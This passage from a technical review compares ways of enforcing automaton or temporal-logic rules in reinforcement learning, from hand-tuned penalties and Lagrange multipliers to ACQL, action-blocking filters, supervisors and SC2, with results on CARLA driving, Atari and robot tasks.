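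The rules forbid different behaviour, so Strict Turn's advantage doesn't show that memory is useless. Even the closest pair, Strict Turn and Loose Turn, differ in how often they penalise a mistake. Bienhoff suggests that agents needed longer to learn from Loose Turn because they broke it less often. The baseline also crashed in more than half of its episodes, and Bienhoff leaves open whether a better driver would still benefit from such penalties.

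### A forgiving range of penalties

Bienhoff recommends a λ of about 1 to 2, roughly 2–5% of the return for a successful episode, and advises testing several values. At 5%, twenty violations would cancel the whole return, and Strict Turn counts each step of steering the wrong way as a violation.

Averaged over the three rules, with and without state augmentation, the collision rates were:

| λ | After 1 million steps | After 2 million steps |
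|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 56.8% | 57.5% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| 0.5 | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| 1 | 53.4% | 54.9% |
| 2 | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 52.3% |

A hundredfold increase in the penalty changed the average collision rate by only about 3 percentage points, and none of these values stopped the agents from learning. The results loosely fit the recommendation. After 2 million steps, a λ of 10 led to no more collisions than a λ of 2, but its average success rate was half a percentage point lower.

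### The same rule as a hand-written penalty

Two years before the thesis, *CIRL* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used a hand-written version of Strict Turn in the same simulator. Its agent first learned to imitate human drivers, then improved through reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent lost 15 points of reward if it steered against a turn command, and 20 if it steered by more than 0.2 in either direction after a command to go straight. It had no steering penalty while following a lane between intersections, so it could weave there without losing reward as long as it stayed off the pavement and out of the oncoming lane.

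Liang and colleagues also rewarded speed, with up to 20 points per step in a turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, a long run of steps at that maximum is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200 points, and the penalty of 15 is 7.5% of that. This is somewhat above the range that Bienhoff recommends, though the comparison is rough because Bienhoff's range is a share of an episode's return rather than of discounted speed rewards.

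The low discount factor may explain why a steering penalty helped even with a collision penalty of 100. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), each step lasted 100 milliseconds. A collision two seconds, or 20 steps, away therefore reduces the return by 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12 points, which is less than the penalty for steering the wrong way now.

To test the steering penalties, Liang and colleagues trained an agent without them and compared success rates on routes with one turn:

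| Test conditions | Without steering penalties | With steering penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 91% | 97% |
| New town | 65% | 71% |
| New weather | 96% | 94% |
| New town and new weather | 76% | 82% |

The penalties raised the success rate by 6 points in three of the four conditions. The evidence is modest because each percentage appears to come from 50 to 100 episodes. With that few episodes, a 6-point difference in the new town would be less than one standard error.

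Liang and colleagues also tested the scale of the whole reward. Multiplying every reward and penalty by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Multiplying them by 10 hardly changed success in the new town, but dividing them by 10 reduced it from 71% to 52%. An agent can therefore train badly because of the reward's overall scale, even if each penalty is the right size relative to the other rewards.

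Hand-written terms like these are still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for jittery steering or throttle among the rewards used in CARLA.

### Formal traffic rules in recent work

Researchers have since moved from steering habits to traffic law, but many of their rules depend only on the current situation. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) wrote parts of the UK Highway Code as logical rules on speed, following distance and giving way. For each possible action, a program predicts the car's state a short time later and scores every applicable rule +1 or −1. The reward is the average score plus a small bonus for rules obeyed, minus the squared difference from an expert driver's action.

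This training raised the share of passed checks from 92.9% to 97.6%, which removed two thirds of the failures. Dagda and colleagues measured this on recorded simulator data, so the agent's actions never affected what happened next. The checks also don't take earlier steps into account, and the designers still had to choose a weight for imitating the expert, which they set to 1.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) designed a reward machine with four states, for keeping or changing lanes at a safe or unsafe distance from other vehicles. As in Strict Turn, the current traffic situation alone determines the state, so this reward machine has no memory. The agent earns reward for speed in the two safe states and nothing in the others. In tests where other cars suddenly forced their way into its lane, the agent avoided collisions in 92.9%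 of episodes, compared with 87.1% without the reward machine. Removing a separate component that replaces unsafe actions had a far larger effect, reducing the figure to 38.8%.

Some traffic rules do depend on the past, such as a German motorway rule that gives a driver a limited time to restore a safe distance after another car cuts in. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) include this rule in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*. They write their rules in signal temporal logic, which handles continuous measurements and time limits. It also scores how clearly the car obeys or breaks each rule, and they use this score as the reward.

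Huang and colleagues trained a separate value estimate for each of three rules to avoid weighing the rules against one another. They still weighted each rule's score by 10 and progress towards the destination by 8, and a planner that combines the three estimates also needs weights. The learned estimate began to fall about 70 metres before a no-overtaking sign, whereas a direct check of the rule reacted at 50 metres. They do not report how often the car broke any of the rules.

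Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, combine a reward machine with rules about duration, such as not staying too close to the car in front for ten steps. The agent observes the machine's state, which gives it the memory these rules require. The designers still set the reward or penalty for each transition by hand. When they changed the penalty for staying out of the right-hand lane, how reliably the agent returned to that lane changed too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead weight their automaton costs in CARLA with a Lagrange multiplier.

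## Can an automaton rule be enforced without choosing a coefficient by hand?

Yes, and it is simple for a rule about the agent's own moves, because software can check each move against the automaton and block any that would complete the forbidden pattern. Rules about the outside world are harder to enforce, since the agent may not know what its actions will lead to. In that case, training can adjust the coefficient, a formula can supply it, or the agent can learn to predict whether it will ever break the rule. These methods replace the hand-picked coefficient with other settings, some of which also need tuning.

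### A multiplier on the automaton's cost

Zhang and colleagues combine the PPO algorithm with rules written in temporal logic:

1. The designer writes each rule as a formula over simple facts, such as "collision" or "the light is green".
2. Software compiles the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, a type that can also express requirements without a deadline, such as "eventually reach the goal".
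3. At every step, the automaton reads which facts are true and outputs a cost if the rule is broken. For a goal that the agent has yet to reach, the cost stays high until it gets there.
4. The program multiplies each rule's cost by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
5. A Lagrange multiplier turns the total into a penalty.

The multiplier replaces λ, but the designer still chooses the weights. Suppose dithering has a weight of 1, over-actuation has a weight of 3, and the weighted total may not exceed 3 per episode. The agent may dither three times or over-actuate once, whichever earns more reward. A separate limit and multiplier for each rule would avoid this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues describe their training update in that form, but they state the problem and their convergence theorem for a single weighted sum.

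The experiments tested the method on driving in CARLA and on a simulated robot that moves between coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until you have reached green". Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Method | Zones: reward | Zones: wall hits | CARLA: collision rate | CARLA: share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 17.95 | 3.7% | 0.262 | 1.3% |
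| Multiplier, no temporal rules | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.233 | 7.7% |
| Temporal rules, stricter limit | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.143 | 7.7% |
| Temporal rules, looser limit | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.170 | 23.6% |

The stricter version lowered the collision rate in CARLA by 45%, but with three runs and standard deviations of about 0.11, the difference is only 1.3 standard errors. It also finished with an average cost of 0.25, above its limit of 0.02, while the looser version met its limit of 0.1. A variant with a loose limit on collisions and no temporal rules completed 26.9% of the route at a collision rate of 0.193, so the temporal rules may not explain the improvement.

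In the zones task, the agent without temporal rules earned the most reward but had a violation cost of 57. Zhang and colleagues don't report the violation cost for their own agents, whose multipliers ended at 0.0048 or less. With a multiplier of 0.0048, even a cost of 57 would subtract only about 0.3 from a reward of 18.

The results also depended on the limit and the multiplier's step size. In CARLA, collision rates ranged from 0.229 to 0.395 across three other limits and from 0.160 to 0.243 across three step sizes, although some of this variation is probably chance. The theorem shows only that training approaches the neighbourhood of a point where small changes bring no improvement. One of its error terms grows with the largest amount by which any policy could exceed the limit, and longer training does not shrink that term. The method adds little to training time, about 4% in the zones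 task and 1% in CARLA.

### A penalty calculated from a formula

A designer who wants a fixed penalty can calculate one that outweighs any possible reward. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, use

penalty = r_max / ((1 − γ)γᵀ)

where r_max is the highest reward for one step and T is the maximum length of an episode. The most an agent could earn, even if it received r_max at every step forever, is r_max/(1 − γ). Dividing by γᵀ makes up for discounting, so a violation on the very last step still costs more than that.

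With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 273 for episodes of 100 steps and about 2.3 million for episodes of 1,000 steps. Like the worst-case bound on λ, it can be far larger than necessary, but it can also be too small when a violation is unlikely.

Zeitler and colleagues tested this penalty on three simulated aircraft tasks. At each step, the agent chose which flight controller to use and earned reward for choosing an experimental one, but it also had to reach a target region and keep a safe distance from other aircraft. With PPO, the best policies met these requirements in every test episode on all three tasks. With SAC and the same penalty, the agent succeeded on two tasks and failed completely on the third, where two aircraft had to share the target region. As with Half-Cheetah, a large enough penalty did not ensure that training found a good policy.

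CPO, which uses a cost limit instead, succeeded in 100%, 0% and 12% of episodes. However, it trained for about 2 million steps, compared with 8 million for the others. Unlike CPO, the calculated penalty is not designed to reduce violations during training.

### Predicting whether the rule will ever be broken

If a designer wants no violations at all, the agent doesn't need to predict how many there will be, only whether there will be any. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, base their method, ACQL, on this idea. Each step has a safety margin c, which is positive while the agent obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. The agent learns the expected value of the smallest margin from now on:

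Q_c(s, a) = E[min(c₀, c₁, c₂, …)]

It then considers only actions for which Q_c is above a limit L, usually 0, and takes the one with the highest expected return.

The automaton determines which safety condition applies at each stage. ACQL compiles the whole task, including its goals, into one automaton and finds the dead ends, the states from which the task can no longer succeed. In every other state, it forbids whatever would lead to a dead end. For example, a robot may have to avoid a region until it reaches its first goal, but be free to enter the region afterwards. The agent observes the automaton's state, so it can tell which stage it is in.

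A minimum is easier to learn than a sum. An agent that is about to break a rule may do so once more or fifty times before the episode ends, and the sum of future costs changes whenever its later behaviour does. The minimum is negative in every case, and the agent only has to get the sign right. The learning target for each step is

γ_c·min(c, Q_c(s′, a′)) + (1 − γ_c)·c

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ_c is a separate discount factor for safety. Suppose the margins on four successive steps are 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2, and the agent is safe afterwards:

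| Step | Margin | Learned value, γ_c = 0.9 | Learned value, γ_c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.03 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.055 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With γ_c = 0.9, the first step looks safe even though a violation is three steps away. ACQL therefore raises γ_c towards 1 during training, on a schedule that the designer sets.

Manganaris and colleagues recommend L = 0 for every task, but this is strict only if the outcome of each action is nearly certain. If the margin is −1 for a violation and +1 otherwise, a policy that breaks the rule with probability p has an expected minimum of 1 − 2p, so it meets the L = 0 threshold whenever p is below one half. To allow a violation in at most one run in a hundred, the designer would have to set L = 0.98.

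The experiments compared ACQL with a method that subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step and another that ends the episode when the agent breaks the rule. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the agent completed the task without a violation, for a moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, in that order.

| Task | ACQL | Penalty of 1,000 | Ending the episode |
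|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two goals in order, no safety rule | 84 / 100 / 99 | 99 / 99 / 91 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Reach a goal and always avoid a region | 100 / 95 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 9 | 4 / 3 / 4 |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60 / 98 / 88 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Visit two goals repeatedly and always avoid a region | 63 / 83 / 78 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The penalty method could reach goals, but almost never safely. Manganaris and colleagues took its penalty of 1,000 from the method's existing code, so another value might have worked better. ACQL was not fully reliable either, with a 60% success rate and a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points over five training runs. This matches three runs that always succeeded and two that never did.

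One test replaced the minimum with the usual discounted sum of costs and kept the rest of ACQL. On tasks with a safety rule, success fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits for the sum. The separate results for those tasks average higher than 75.4%, but the drop is too large for this discrepancy to matter. Another test removed hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at reaching wherever the agent ended up. Success across all tasks except the repeating one fell from 91.5% to 12.9%, so ACQL's advantage over the other methods does not come from the safety constraint alone.

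They also trained a policy to move a robot arm past two obstacles in a storage cabinet. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then worked on the real arm, in a cabinet that matched the simulation exactly.

ACQL provably converges to the best safe policy if there are finitely many states and actions and the learning rates shrink at suitable speeds. The proof does not cover safety before convergence, and the agent learns which actions are unsafe partly by trying them.

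### Blocking the last move of a forbidden pattern

Quint and colleagues also tested a method that needs no penalty. Before the agent acts, the program checks whether the action with the highest estimated value would move the automaton into a violation state. If so, it tries the next-best action, and so on until it finds one that is allowed. For example, if the steering agent has just gone left, right, left and ranks right first and straight second, the vehicle goes straight.

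They applied this filter in training, testing or both. The table shows reward per episode, with violations per 100 steps in brackets. With the filter on in testing, there were no violations in any game.

| Game and rule | No filter | Training and testing | Testing only | Training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, over-actuation | 272 (13.59) | 302 | 315 | 320 (0.09) |
| Breakout, dithering | 272 (0.12) | 295 | 275 | 277 (0.007) |
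| Breakout, paddle far from ball | 272 (13.40) | 218 | 229 | 282 (0.11) |
| Seaquest, over-actuation | 2,250 (9.74) | 1,927 | 1,896 | 1,900 (8.30) |
| Seaquest, dithering | 2,250 (1.61) | 2,285 | 2,268 | 2,256 (0.01) |
| Space Invaders, over-actuation | 605 (10.88) | 587 | 583 | 583 (14.62) |
| Space Invaders, bullet too close | 605 (0) | 614 | 614 | 734 (0) |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 605 (0.53) | 627 | 627 | 624 (0.008) |

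Blocking dithering with the filter did not reduce the agents' reward in any of the three games. In Seaquest, the penalty that minimised dithering had lowered the reward and still left some violations, so the filter did better on both reward and violations.

Strict obedience to the paddle rule in Breakout reduced the agent's reward more, by 16–20%, probably because good play sometimes requires the paddle to be far from the ball. A small penalty had raised the reward but only halved the violations.

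It is unclear exactly how much the filter reduces reward. Agents trained with the filter earned 282 points when tested without it and 218 when tested with it, although they would have broken the rule only about twice per episode. The filter's few corrections may have come at critical moments, but other differences between the runs could also matter. Under the bullet rule, agents trained with the filter never broke the rule when tested without it, so the filter had nothing to correct. They still earned 734 points with it off and 614 with it on.

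Using the filter only in training nearly eliminated dithering, but over-actuation in Space Invaders was more frequent than with no filter. The filter blocks a fourth move in the same direction, so the agent is never penalized for that move and never learns its value. Once the filter is off, whether the agent makes the move depends on how the network extrapolates from other situations. A designer who needs the rule to hold must therefore leave the filter on.

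The filter as tested requires a ranked list of discrete actions. For continuous controls, a designer would need another way to choose a replacement, such as picking the nearest safe action, which Yun and colleagues' safety layer does.

### When no permitted action is left

The filter can guarantee zero violations only if at least one action is always allowed. This was true of all the rules that Quint and colleagues tested. For the steering agent, going straight never completes a forbidden pattern, but a rule about the track can forbid it. Suppose the vehicle has gone left, right, left and is now in the leftmost lane behind a parked cart. Going straight would hit the cart, going left would leave the road, and going right would complete the forbidden dithering pattern. The vehicle should have gone straight one step earlier, but a program that checks only the next move detects the problem too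 late. To avoid such traps, the program must check further ahead, which requires information about the track ahead.

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, analyses the same kind of filter under the name "supervisor", a term from control theory. In one example, a robot must not turn right twice in a row because its motor might fail. The supervisor can enforce such a rule without knowledge of the environment, but if it blocks every action, the episode ends early.

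According to Chen, the agent can still learn the true value of every action if, for each state and action, some permitted route leads to that state and leaves the action available. With the ban on two right turns, the robot can still try a right turn in a cell that it enters from below. But if it may turn right only after two moves up, it can never turn right in the bottom two rows of a grid. Checking this condition in advance requires a known environment without randomness. Even when the condition holds, the agent may be unable to take an action that it has learned is valuable. The steering agent could learn a marker's value by reaching it on a harmless route, but the supervisor would still stop it from collecting that marker at the end of a zigzag.

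The supervisor cannot control some events. Raman and colleagues apply a test from control theory: after any permitted history, the rule must also permit every uncontrollable event that could happen next. Suppose the vehicle can skid one lane to the right at any time and the automaton counts a skid as a right turn. After left, right, left, a skid would complete the forbidden pattern, so no supervisor can enforce the original rule. A supervisor can enforce a stricter rule that blocks the second left. Before training begins, designers can use a general method from control theory to find the least restrictive rule that can be enforced.

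Raman and colleagues' warehouse robot had to collect three items in order and return without making a U-turn. If it accidentally dropped the first item, it had to put down the other two and pick all three up again in order. After 500,000 training episodes, it completed the task optimally in every test. The supervisor needed no penalty for U-turns, but the designers still set the rewards for collection order by hand. These ranged from −20 per step after a wrong pickup to −1 once the robot had all three items.

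### What the designer must know and set

Of these methods, only blocking actions can prevent violations from the first training step. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli) points out that guarantees for Lagrangian methods are asymptotic and may not hold during training. Its method extends blocking to environments with randomness, where the designer specifies an acceptable probability of violation. It limits how often the agent may take a risky action instead of banning the action. For example, if the permitted risk is 10%, an action leads to a violation 20% of the time, and the alternative is completely safe, the agent may take the risky action with a probability of at most one half.

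SC2 keeps to the permitted risk throughout training, and a permitted choice always exists. But it needs the probability of every outcome of every action. It also calculates the achievable safety of each state in advance, which limits it to environments with separate, countable states. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states.

| Method | Needed besides the rule | Violations in training | Violations afterwards | Still set by hand |
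|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | Nothing | Yes | Near the limit on average, if training succeeds | Limits, weights between rules, step size |
| Calculated penalty | Highest reward and episode length | Yes | None if training finds the best policy and violations are not just rare risks | Discount factor, episode length |
| Predicted minimum (ACQL) | A safety margin for each condition | Yes | None if training converges and outcomes are nearly certain | Margin, limit, schedule for γ_c |
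| One-step filter | The symbol each action would produce | None if an action is always allowed | None while the filter stays on | Nothing beyond the rule |
| SC2 | All outcome probabilities | Within the permitted risk | Within the permitted risk | Permitted risk |

All five methods need a correct description of the rule, and the automaton-based ones also need an automaton of manageable size. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) removes the need for an automaton. It trains one network to predict, from the history so far, whether the agent will satisfy the specification. A second network chooses the actions, taking the first network's internal features as input in place of an automaton state. A program still has to check completed runs to label them for training.

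On a task for a simulated four-legged robot, this agent earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for the better of two methods that used the automaton. A simple classifier could recover the true automaton state from the predictor's features 99.6% of the time, so the network had learned to store nearly the same information as the automaton.

The method can also handle rules that no finite automaton can express, such as "do job A any number of times, then job B equally often". An automaton for this rule needs more states for each extra repetition, and one that counts only to 15 has 137. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to do each job nine times, while an agent trained with the automaton-based method stopped at two.

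The method gives no guarantee during training, and the designer still has to choose a different coefficient, β. The agent weights each training run by exp(βR), where R is the run's reward. Brozovich and colleagues tried eight values of β. With β = 10 the agent averaged 7.4 repetitions, but with β = 1 it never got past the first.
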